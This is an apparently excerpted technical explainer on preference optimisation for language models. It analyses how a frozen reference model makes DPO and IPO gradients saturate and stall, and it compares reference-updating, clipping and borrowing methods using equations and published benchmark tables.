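Some decline in the likelihood of the chosen responses is normal. If the reference was fine-tuned on these responses, they resemble its own typical output, so their average log-ratio between policy and reference is roughly minus the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, measured on the reference's output. This average starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, and dropped only later.

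A fall matters more when the chosen responses are ones the model should actually produce, such as correct proofs, human demonstrations or answers from a much stronger model. If the chosen response is merely the better of two mediocre answers, probability may be moving to something better. The loss can't show which is happening, so a trainer needs other measurements:

- The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, plotted separately. A widening margin can hide a fall in both. *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text, found that the chosen responses' implicit reward under DPO rose at first and declined markedly after step 1,000.
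- The KL divergence from the starting model, estimated on fresh samples from the policy. It can reveal movement towards responses that are not in the data.
- The average length of those samples, compared with the starting model's.
- The quality of answers to held-out prompts at several checkpoints, including some in the first quarter of the run. For safety training, this should include refusal rates.

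Shi and colleagues suggest another warning sign, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. With DPO and IPO, this entropy rose at first and then began to fall, often at about the same time as quality. With the SLiC-like loss, it kept rising even as quality fell. The warning sign for that loss was a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which made the output more random and can lead a model to mix languages.

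## How can a frozen reference stall a long training run?

A frozen reference can slow a long training run while there is still something to learn. DPO's updates shrink as the relative margin grows, sometimes before the policy ranks a pair correctly. A large β makes them shrink sooner, and the old reference may be a poor match for data that arrive late in a run.

### One fixed number per pair

A frozen reference adds one constant to each pair, the reference margin. In DPO this constant changes the size of the pair's gradient but not its direction. The example pair has a policy margin of 2 and a reference margin of −2, which gives a gradient weight of 0.40 at β = 0.1. With a reference margin of −20 the weight would be 0.10, and with +20 it would be 0.86.

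However, a training step adds up the gradients of a whole batch, and each pair's weight determines how much it contributes, so the reference does affect the direction of the combined update. In IPO, the reference can even reverse the update on a single pair. With a target of 5 and a policy margin of 2, IPO widens the policy margin if the reference margin is −2 and narrows it if the reference margin is −4.

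### Saturation

DPO's gradient weight is σ(−z), where z is β times the relative margin. The weight is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.12 at z = 2 and 0.018 at z = 4.

A short calculation shows how much this slows training. Suppose that training uses one pair and very small steps, and that the gradient of the policy margin keeps a constant length. Then z grows in proportion to the weight:

dz/dt = c · σ(−z) = c / (1 + e^z)

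Here t is training time, and c combines the learning rate, β² and the squared length of the gradient. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^z and integrating from z = 0 at t = 0 gives

z + e^z = 1 + ct

Once z is large, e^z outweighs everything else on the left, so z is roughly log(ct). If the example pair took 100 steps to reach its relative margin of 4, further progress at β = 0.1 would look like this:

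| Relative margin | z | Gradient weight | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 | 940 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 6,500 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.0025 | 46,000 |

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the same logarithmic law for DPO and show that IPO's margin approaches its target exponentially, closing the same fraction of the remaining gap in each unit of time. They report that measured margins in five model families followed the predicted curves, but they had to replace β with a fitted value between about a quarter and a half of the nominal one, so the experiments support the shape of the curves better than their speed.

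The optimiser also affects the speed of training. Most trainers use Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If every gradient shrinks tenfold, Adam's steps soon return to roughly their old length. A saturated run can therefore move faster than the table suggests. Xu and colleagues treat Adam as a rescaling of training time, and claim only that the margin is bounded under IPO but not under DPO.

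Adam doesn't restore the balance between pairs. Suppose 90% of the pairs have reached z = 4 and the other 10% are still at z = 0. The average weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.066, and the unlearned pairs contribute about three quarters of the total weight. Xu and colleagues call this gradient concentration. They add that conflicting updates from the hard pairs can shrink the margins of well-learned pairs again. The hard pairs may include wrong labels and preferences that the policy cannot represent, so most of the gradient in a saturated run may come from the least useful data.

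Saturation can occur without a reference. Xu and colleagues write that reference-free methods avoid the decay that a frozen reference causes, but they also classify SimPO's weight as saturating, since SimPO uses the same logistic function. The reference changes the point from which DPO measures progress. Some fading of the weight is desirable, as the failure of the "unlikelihood" loss suggests, but it becomes a problem when it affects pairs that still need training.

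#### The flattening of the loss

Gorbatovski and colleagues made a related argument in 2024 about the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the model's weights change. For one pair, with ∇ and ∇² for first and second derivatives with respect to those weights, it is

curvature = −σ(−z) · ∇²z + σ(−z) · σ(z) · ∇z ∇zᵀ

Both terms contain σ(−z), so the surface flattens as z grows. The factor in front of ∇z ∇zᵀ falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.10 at z = 2 and 0.018 at z = 4. The researchers suggest that if the responses in the data lose probability early in a run, this flattening makes the drop hard to reverse.

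The researchers present this as a hypothesis, but it is incomplete. Even at full strength, DPO's gradient only widens the margin between the two responses, so a more curved surface would not necessarily raise the probability of either one. The argument also fits IPO less well. The researchers derive a similar formula for IPO and conclude that its curvature declines too, but one of the formula's two terms does not shrink as the policy approaches the target, and IPO slows down mainly because it is close to that target.

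### When the signal fades on a pair that is still wrong

On a pessimistic pair, the policy can improve a lot on the reference and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The gradient shrinks anyway, an effect that *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls premature satisfaction. In the paper's example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1. The relative margin is 2, so the gradient weight is only 0.12, although the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one.

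A β of 1 is far above the usual values for DPO, and the effect depends on β multiplied by the reference margin. The policy ranks a pair correctly once its own margin passes zero. At that point the relative margin equals the reference margin with its sign reversed. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves, the DPO loss must therefore fall to log(1 + e^(β × reference margin)) before the order is right. The table applies this to four pairs, with step counts that use the same assumptions as before:

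| Reference margin | Loss needed, β = 0.1 | Weight at that point, β = 0.1 | Steps to get there, β = 0.1 | Weight at that point, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 50 | 0.50 |
| −20 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 940 | 0.45 |
| −50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 17,000 | 0.38 |
| −100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 2.5 million | 0.27 |

Premature satisfaction hardly matters for the example pair, whose margin is −2, but it makes the pair at −100 practically impossible to correct at β = 0.1. A difference in length can easily produce margins this large. If both responses average −1 per token and the chosen one is 100 tokens longer, the reference margin is −100 whatever their quality. The pairs that the ranking paper identified as hard to learn were much longer than the easy ones. So when the reference gives the chosen response a lower total log-probability, the reason may be length more than a mistaken preference.

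#### How often policies rank pairs correctly

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. It is stricter than the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward, which only requires the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to be higher under the policy than under the reference.

Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on the UltraFeedback training pairs with three versions of Llama-3-8B. The stronger versions were pessimistic less often, but even one already trained with SimPO was pessimistic on about 45% of pairs. After they trained an SFT version of Llama-3-8B with DPO, it ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly.

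*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* follows individual pairs through the training of GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. In the Pythia run it describes in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly by the time the validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening margins that were already positive.

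They also calculated how a perfectly optimised policy would rank pairs that several people had judged. For the DPO versions of Zephyr and Tülu 2, this policy would rank about 99% of the pairs correctly at a middling value of β, whereas the actual models ranked 42% correctly. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the models' accuracy to 54% and 53%, compared with 97% to 98% for the perfectly optimised policies. The optimum of the DPO objective is thus compatible with nearly perfect rankings, but training ended far from it. Fading gradients could explain the gap, but so could short training or overfitting.

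A policy that ranks answers more accurately doesn't always write better ones. In the same paper's tests on Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference. As the policy moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The label can also be wrong when the reference is right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger push on pessimistic pairs may then amplify the error, so the fading can protect the model.

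#### IPO can stop completely

In IPO, the gradient on a pessimistic pair can fall to zero while the policy still prefers the rejected response. With β = 0.1, the target is a relative margin of 5. If the reference margin is −7, the loss reaches zero at a policy margin of −2, where the rejected response is still 7.4 times as probable as the chosen one, so more training on this pair won't help. If training on other pairs happened to raise its policy margin to 0, the relative margin would be 7 and IPO would push it back down. DPO's gradient never quite reaches zero. Reducing β to 0.01 would raise IPO's target to 50 and allow a policy margin of 43.

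### A β that is too large

z reaches 2 at a relative margin of 20 when β = 0.1, and at a margin of 200 when β = 0.01. If the reference is the SFT model that training is meant to improve, a large β can therefore limit how much the policy improves, however long the run.

The runs in which Liu and colleagues brought DPO past ORPO by lowering β also show what happens to the rankings. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models for three passes, using each model's own SFT version as the reference, and chose checkpoints by validation loss. AlpacaEval 2 scores include the correction for length:

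| β | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, ranking accuracy | Tulu 2, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | Degenerate output | 68.0% |

Lowering β steadily improved both policies' rankings, but the accuracy of their implicit rewards changed much less, staying between 72% and 78%. One would expect this if a large β lets the loss fall while many pairs remain in the wrong order.

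Answer quality peaked at an intermediate β, and Tulu 2's output broke down at the β that gave the highest ranking accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that with a smaller β, more tokens had probabilities very different from those under the reference, which they think makes the model unstable. Correcting most of the pairs required a β too small to protect the rest of the model's behaviour.

Reducing β also makes each gradient smaller, because β multiplies it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* describes the combined effect with a rough model in which training on a pair stops once β · σ(−z) falls below a fixed tolerance. The relative margin at that point is

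stopping margin = log( β / tolerance − 1 ) / β

With a gradient tolerance of 0.005, the stopping margin is about 9 at β = 0.5, 29 at β = 0.1 and 55 at β = 0.02. At β = 0.01 it is zero, because the gradient is already at the tolerance when training begins. A run can therefore stall because β is too large or too small. Dividing the loss by β prevents the stall at small β, and the stopping margin then grows in proportion to 1/β. Adam has much the same effect because it rescales small gradients, which may be why Liu and colleagues' sweep shows no sign of overly weak updates.

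### New data and an old reference

The data can also change during a run, as in curriculum learning, where the trainer starts with easy preference pairs and moves on to harder ones. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization (2025)* warns that a fixed reference can become stale over the stages, which leads to large log-ratios and noisy gradients. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) expect either instability or vanishing gradients when hard pairs from other models are introduced late in training.

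A new response can be very improbable under the reference without causing trouble. If the policy gives both responses in a new pair the same probabilities as the reference does, the relative margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5, however small those probabilities are. Problems begin when earlier training has already changed the two responses by different amounts. Here is an invented pair that the policy has not yet trained on:

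| | Under the reference | Under the policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −300 | −290 | +10 |
| Rejected response | −280 | −285 | −5 |

The policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −5, but its margin relative to the reference is 15. This relative margin includes progress the policy made on other pairs, so at β = 0.1 the pair's gradient weight starts at 0.18. Replacing the reference with a copy of the current policy would bring the weight back to 0.5.

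If earlier training had moved both responses equally far in the opposite directions, the relative margin would be −15 and DPO's weight would be 0.82. That is a stronger push than usual, but the weight can never exceed 1, twice its starting value. IPO's gradient has no such limit. With a target of 5, it would be four times as large on this pair as at the start of training, so instability is a more plausible danger with IPO. KTO has the opposite weakness, since it gives almost no weight to a good response that earlier training has made much less likely.

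Li and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, which answers questions about images. They trained in three stages with 5,000, 9,000 and 7,000 pairs and compared a frozen reference with one that they replaced between stages. The table shows how often the model described things that were not in the image, on two tests:

| Order of the data | Reference | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
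|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | Updated | 7.0% | 32.3% |
| Easy to hard | Frozen | 9.7% | 37.5% |
| Unsorted | Updated | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Unsorted | Frozen | 9.0% | 41.7% |

Updating the reference helped more when the data changed from stage to stage, as the mismatch explanation predicts. But with sorted data, the gains were eight answers out of 300 on Object HalBench and five out of 96 on MMHal-Bench. The frozen reference also scored slightly better for overall quality on MMHal-Bench, 3.22 against 3.16. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the pattern is only suggestive.

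### Does a growing KL penalty take over?

A common explanation for stalls is that the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, until it outweighs the preference signal. Li and colleagues partly justify updating the reference this way, writing that each update effectively resets the penalty to zero.

DPO's loss has no separate KL penalty that could grow, so the policy can move far from the reference without changing the loss on a pair, as long as the relative margin stays the same. Updating the reference resets this margin, and with it the gradient weight.

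The explanation fits objectives with an explicit KL penalty much better than it fits DPO. Near the reference, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the pull back towards the reference strengthens as the policy moves away. Progress stops when this pull balances the push from the reward. In DPO, the push on a pair weakens, but nothing pulls the policy back unless other training examples conflict with that pair.

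Two reinforcement-learning projects illustrate how an explicit KL penalty can slow training. *Scaling Up RL (2025)* trained reasoning models for unusually long periods and found that the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss and shrink the updates. The researchers kept the penalty because it stabilised training and preserved variety in the model's outputs, but they periodically replaced the reference. *Kevin (2025)* trained a model to write CUDA kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. The reward levelled off with a KL coefficient of only 0.001, and the researchers concluded that the penalty slowed learning. This was a single comparison, and they used other means to keep training stable, including tight limits on the size of the gradient.

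We can't infer how DPO behaves from either result. A large KL divergence in a DPO run shows that the policy has moved away from the reference, but the divergence may not be what is limiting the run's progress.

### Telling a stall from other plateaus

A flat training curve has several possible causes, and the learning-rate schedule is the easiest to overlook. Many DPO runs reduce the learning rate to zero by the end. Over the last tenth of a run, a linear schedule, as in Gorbatovski and colleagues, averages about 5% of the peak rate, and a cosine schedule, as in Yuan and colleagues, averages about 1%. Margins would barely move at the end of such a run even if every gradient weight were still 0.5.

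Gradient weights can also remain substantial at true convergence. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the policy cannot distinguish them from the correct ones. Xu and colleagues show that DPO then settles where z = log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At that point, correctly labelled pairs have a weight of 0.1 and wrongly labelled pairs a weight of 0.9. Because there are nine times as many correct labels, the two groups' contributions cancel and the average gradient is zero. If the policy memorises individual pairs instead, all the weights shrink towards zero.

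The most useful diagnostic is therefore each pair's gradient weight, recorded alongside its policy margin. Many pairs with negative policy margins and very small weights suggest that the reference is causing the stall. Length-normalised margins are also worth recording, because a long chosen response can make the raw margin negative through its length alone.

A trainer can then test the likely causes by continuing from one checkpoint in several short runs, each with a single change:

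| Cause of the plateau | What the records show | Change that should restart progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fading signal from the reference | Small weights on many pairs that are still in the wrong order | A newer reference or a smaller β |
| Decayed learning rate | Substantial weights, but margins that hardly move | A higher learning rate |
| Exhausted data | Small weights and correct order on the training pairs, with no further gain on held-out pairs | New preference pairs |
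| Convergence | Substantial weights whose pushes cancel | None of these |

The causes can occur together, so more than one change may help, but making two changes at once makes it hard to tell which one helped. *Scaling Up RL*, for instance, reset the optimiser's running averages whenever it replaced the reference, so a gain after a reset could come from either change.

These runs can't be compared by training loss, because the loss depends on the reference and β as well as on the policy. Replacing the reference with a copy of the policy returns the loss on every pair to 0.69 without changing the model. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the loss on the example pair from 0.51 to 0.67. Policy margins on held-out pairs remain comparable because they don't involve the reference, but the quality of new answers matters most.

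### How little evidence comes from long runs

Most of the experiments behind these explanations were short. Gorbatovski and colleagues made one pass over each dataset, about 480 steps on UltraFeedback and 1,260 on Anthropic's dialogues. Yuan and colleagues also stopped after one pass. Xu and colleagues show margins over 2,000 steps, but with an effective batch size of 4, that is only about 8,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues made three passes, or roughly 6,000 steps.

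Experiments suggest that, with a fixed set of pairs, quality often peaks before saturation matters. In the five-pass Pythia run, the longest test by number of passes, DPO eventually corrected many more rankings, so the gradients had not faded completely. But this happened long after the validation loss had begun to rise. In the over-optimisation experiments, many of the runs with a small β gave their best answers after a quarter of the data.

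A fading signal should matter more when a run keeps receiving useful new pairs. Testing this would require two long DPO runs with the same steady supply of fresh data and the same constant learning rate, one with a frozen reference and one with a reference that changes. None of these studies made that comparison.

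## What happens when the reference is updated, replaced or dropped?

A trainer who suspects that an old reference is slowing a run can update it, change its effect on individual pairs, replace it with another model or drop it. Each option has raised benchmark scores in some experiments. Updating the reference also lets the policy move further from its starting model, and in the ideal case a short calculation shows how much further.

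### Trust-region updates

In 2024, Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), along with TR-IPO and TR-KTO. The name comes from optimisation methods that search a limited region around the current point and then centre a new region on the result. The loss keeps its form, and only the reference changes:

- A **hard update** copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ (tau) training steps.
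- A **soft update** blends the two sets of weights after every step: new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference.

On the example pair, a hard update replaces the reference's log-probabilities, −42 and −40, with the policy's current values, −41 and −43. The reference margin rises from −2 to 2, so the relative margin drops from 4 to 0. At β = 0.1, DPO's gradient weight rises from 0.40 back to 0.5. On a pair with a relative margin of 40, the weight would rise from 0.018 to 0.5.

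In IPO, a hard update changes the policy margin that training aims for. With a target of 5, training on the example pair would stop at a policy margin of 3 under the frozen reference and 7 under the updated one. In KTO, a hard update resets every log-ratio to zero, where the gradient weight is at its maximum of 0.25. If earlier training had pushed a good response so far below the baseline that KTO had almost stopped learning from it, that response gets full weight again.

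Updating the reference also removes the baseline for measuring earlier damage. If a chosen response's log-probability has dropped from −42 to −50, the shortfall that DPO-Positive penalises is 8 before a hard update and 0 after it.

Soft updates can keep the reference very close to the policy. If the policy moves at a steady pace, the reference trails it by (1 − α)/α steps, which is nine steps at α = 0.1 and two-thirds of a step at α = 0.6. When the lag is this short, relative margins stay close to zero and DPO's weights close to 0.5. At α = 1 the weights would stay at 0.5, so DPO would push as constantly as the failed "unlikelihood" loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues found training unstable at α = 0.9 and with hard updates fewer than 16 steps apart.

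### How the original anchor loosens

Suppose that every round of training uses the same reward r and reaches its exact optimum, which then becomes the reference for the next round. With π₀ for the starting model and ∝ for "proportional to", the formula for the best policy gives

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( 2r(y)/β )

and after K rounds

π_K(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( K · r(y)/β ) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / (β/K) )

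K rounds at β are therefore equivalent to one round at β/K. In the earlier example of three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, one round at β = 1 changes the probabilities to 18%, 29% and 53%. A second round changes them to 4%, 16% and 80%, the same as a single round at β = 0.5. After ten rounds, the third response has a probability above 99.9%.

Each round keeps the policy close to the previous round's result, but nothing keeps it close to the starting model over many rounds. With enough rounds, the policy collapses onto the response with the highest reward, which is what the KL penalty was meant to prevent. Under IPO, it collapses onto the response with the highest win rate.

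Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether updating the reference is just a roundabout way of lowering β. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues at several values of β, and GPT-4 scored the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. With an updated reference, the policy could move further from the starting model before quality declined than it could with a frozen one, and the best scores were higher.

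DPO at β = 0.01 and TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended up at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Hard updates every 512 steps divided the run of about 1,260 steps into three rounds, and 0.03/3 is 0.01. The match with the formula may be partly luck, because no round reached its exact optimum and the soft-update version made far more updates at the same β. But TR-DPO's answers were clearly better at this divergence. It also left both the chosen and the rejected responses more probable than DPO did, which suggests that less probability had moved to responses outside the data.

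The formula can't explain that difference because it assumes that training controls the probability of every possible response. Real training uses only a few responses and stops early, so two runs can move the same distance and produce different models. The researchers attribute the difference to the curvature that updating the reference restores to the loss, but they did not test this explanation against others.

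### What the experiments found

In the researchers' small test with short sequences, plain DPO and IPO shifted some probability outside the training pair. When the reference was updated softly, or with hard updates every eight steps, the chosen sequence gained probability and the seven sequences outside the pair lost it. These results are averages over 100 random seeds, but the network could produce only nine sequences, so there were few others that probability could shift to.

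The largest gains came from Llama-3-8B, which the researchers fine-tuned on chat data and then trained on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 scores include the correction for length:

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, frozen | AlpacaEval 2, soft (α = 0.8) | AlpacaEval 2, hard (τ = 32) | Arena-Hard, frozen | Arena-Hard, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% | 15.9% | 20.2% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
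| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |

Two of the researchers' choices favour the updated reference. They copied the scores in the frozen columns from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper, whose set-up they had reproduced. They also tried 13 update settings for each loss on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and the settings in the table are among the best for DPO and IPO.

Independent runs suggest that the gain is real but smaller. In their work on premature satisfaction, Yuan and colleagues measured 24.3% for DPO and 31.8% for TR-DPO on the same kind of model. Their plain KTO run reached 23.6%, higher than any TR-KTO score that Gorbatovski and colleagues reported for this model.

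GPT-4 compared answers from Pythia models trained with updated and frozen references, at three sizes, on dialogue and Reddit summaries. Hard updates won more often than they lost in 15 of 18 comparisons, and soft updates in 10 of 18. The three biggest leads, 14 to 17 points, came from hard updates on summaries with the two larger models. These leads are hard to attribute to the update because, according to the listed settings, a run took about 570 steps. With τ = 512, the only update therefore came about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate had fallen to roughly an eighth of its peak. Differences between runs, or settings that the paper doesn't list, may have contributed.

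Some update schedules did serious harm. On dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, updating every 64 steps made all three methods worse than with a frozen reference:

| Loss | Updated reference wins | Ties | Frozen reference wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.6% | 19.4% | 51.0% |
| IPO | 31.2% | 15.8% | 53.0% |
| KTO | 2.6% | 9.4% | 88.0% |

That schedule produced about 19 updates, compared with about 14 in the successful Llama runs, so the number of updates alone doesn't determine whether they help. KTO's results were erratic. It lost heavily even with α = 0.1, the gentlest soft update tested, and with a single hard update at step 1,024. These losses look more like unstable training than a steady effect of moving the reference.

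Hard updates to the reference added 3% to 4% to training time, and soft updates added 4% to 7%. Memory may be the larger overhead. Stored reference margins become outdated at every update, so the trainer has to keep the reference in memory or recompute the margins.

### Resets in long reinforcement-learning runs

Replacing the reference is also an established technique in prolonged reinforcement learning. *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps. When validation results stalled or got worse, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reinitialised the optimiser, and the model then improved.

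*ProRL* is evidence that a long run can survive several resets, but this applies only partly to DPO. A reset removes a real obstacle when the objective has an explicit KL penalty, but in DPO it only restores the gradient weights. *ProRL* also trained on new answers that programs could check, so the reward could reflect when a change had made the answers worse, whereas an offline DPO run keeps using the same pairs.

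### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues leave the reference frozen and ignore it on the pairs where it favours the rejected response. Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces DPO's relative margin with

policy margin − max(0, reference margin)

HyPO clips the example pair's reference margin from −2 to 0. This reduces the relative margin from 4 to 2 and raises the gradient weight at β = 0.1 from 0.40 to 0.45. The difference is much greater for a pair with a reference margin of −50. When the policy is about to rank the chosen response above the rejected one, DPO's weight has shrunk to 0.0067, while HyPO's is still 0.5. If the reference already favours the chosen response, the two losses are identical.

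In a run with otherwise identical settings, HyPO ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. Its answers also won 55.9% of direct comparisons. For the main results, the researchers added two more changes. They used a model already trained with SimPO as the reference, and they subtracted a further 10 from every relative margin, which they call a home advantage. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

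| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | HyPO with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 22.6% | 24.9% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1% | 36.5% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 24.3% | 31.8% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

Clipping accounts for only about half of HyPO's lead over DPO. The researchers tested HyPO without its other additions on the two Llama models and averaged the AlpacaEval 2 scores with and without the length correction. Clipping alone beat DPO by 4.7 points, and the additions contributed another 4.2. The researchers don't report a DPO run with the stronger reference and no clipping, which would show how much DPO gains from that reference.

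HyPO loses part of DPO's theoretical basis. If judges split evenly on the example pair, there is no preference to learn, and DPO leaves the policy margin at the reference's −2. HyPO moves it to −1, because it clips the reference margin when the less probable response wins but not when the other one does. HyPO therefore shifts probability towards responses that were unlikely under the starting model, even without evidence that they are better.

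The HyPO paper notes that the method's extra push can be harmful when the reference is right and the label is wrong. HyPO also gives this push to pairs where the reference looks pessimistic only because the chosen response is long. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, HyPO beat DPO by 16.5 points in raw win rate but by only 3.8 points after length correction, which suggests that much of the raw gain came from longer answers.

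### Borrowing a stronger reference

The reference doesn't have to be an earlier version of the policy. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO, using either their own SFT versions or a more capable model as the reference. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score over several values of β:

| Policy | Before DPO | Its own SFT version as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
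|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tulu 2 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

The strongest reference was not always the best. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.4% on its own but helped Mistral less than Mistral's own SFT version did. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as its reference, Tulu 2 fell below its score before DPO, and at β = 0.1 or lower its output degenerated. The researchers suspect that the reference has to be similar to the policy. Each policy did best with a reference from its own model family (Tulu 2 is a fine-tuned Llama 2), but two policies are too few to establish a rule about compatibility. The policy and reference need not share a token vocabulary, because DPO only needs the log-probability of each whole response.

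Borrowing a reference changes DPO's target, because the optimal policy is the reference reweighted by reward. Training therefore also pulls the policy towards the borrowed model. The successful combinations worked best at β = 1, about 50 to 100 times the best value when the reference was the policy's own SFT version. At β = 1, the optimal policy stays close to the reference. Mistral scored 20.3%, almost the same as its borrowed reference's 20.6%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from imitating a better model.

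*Pre-DPO* (2025) makes a compatible reference by training twice. The first run produces an improved model, which serves as the reference for a second run from the original starting model. The second run gives more weight to pairs that the first learned well, because they have high reference margins, and less to pairs it could not learn, perhaps because their labels were wrong. HyPO instead increases the weight of pairs where the reference disagrees with the label, so the better choice depends on how much one trusts the labels.

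### Accepting an update only after a check

A trainer can also test a new reference before adopting it. Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write programs and solve optimisation problems. Automatic evaluators scored its attempts, and pairs of better and worse attempts became the training data. Their method, Evolving DPO (EvoDPO), proposes a new reference after each phase and adopts it only if it passes two tests on a random sample of prompts:

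- Its average score must exceed the current reference's by a small threshold.
- Its KL divergence from the current reference, averaged over the tokens of existing responses, must not exceed 0.002.

The check accepted 67.5% of proposals on a decision task with changing rewards and 37% on a physics task. It accepted only 7.7% on packing items into bins and 4% on planning short routes, so the reference was nearly frozen on those two tasks.

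The experiments don't show how much the check helps. The researchers tested the moving reference on its own, with the check switched off. Performance was unchanged on the decision task and less than 1% better on the route and bin tasks, while the error on the physics task fell by about 80%. The full system did best on all four tasks, but it added both the check and advice from larger language models at the same time.

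The paper also has a theoretical result about regret, the reward lost by not always acting optimally. It considers T rounds of choices while the true preferences drift by a total amount V. The learner estimates preferences from the most recent T^κ comparisons, where κ lies between 0 and 1. With high probability, and with logarithmic factors left out, total regret grows no faster than

T^κ · V + T^(1 − κ/2) + T^(1 − κ) + V

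With κ = ½ and a fixed total drift, cumulative regret grows no faster than roughly T^¾, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the reference is frozen, regret can grow in proportion to T, because the KL penalty keeps pulling the policy towards an outdated model.

Jeon and colleagues describe the analysis as deliberately stylised. It assumes a finite set of actions, rewards that are linear in known features, and a new reference in every round, with no check. The assumption that comparisons are informative about every feature rules out the gaps in coverage that let real policies drift towards bad responses, so the theorem covers the benefit of a looser anchor but little of the danger.

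Small accepted steps can also add up, because the check measures KL divergence only from the current reference. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so ten steps of 0.002 per token in the same direction would put the policy at a divergence of about 0.2 per token from the starting model, 100 times the limit for one step.

### Errors carried from round to round

An updated reference carries forward whatever the previous round learned, including its mistakes. If round k learns the reward r plus an error e_k, the formula for repeated rounds becomes

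log( π_K(y)/π₀(y) ) = [ K · r(y) + e₁(y) + … + e_K(y) ] / β + constant

Over K rounds, independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as the square root of K, while the true reward's contribution grows in proportion to K. An error that recurs in every round, such as a judge's bias towards long answers, grows as fast as the true reward, and there is no penalty for distance from the starting model to limit it.

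Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested repeated rounds with noisy labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness data for three rounds, with the latest policy as the next reference. A reward model labelled new answers after each round, and the researchers then flipped some of the labels. Their alternative is to build the reference by averaging the weights of all the policies so far, with learned proportions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the answers to those of the SFT model:

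| Labels flipped | Latest policy as reference, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

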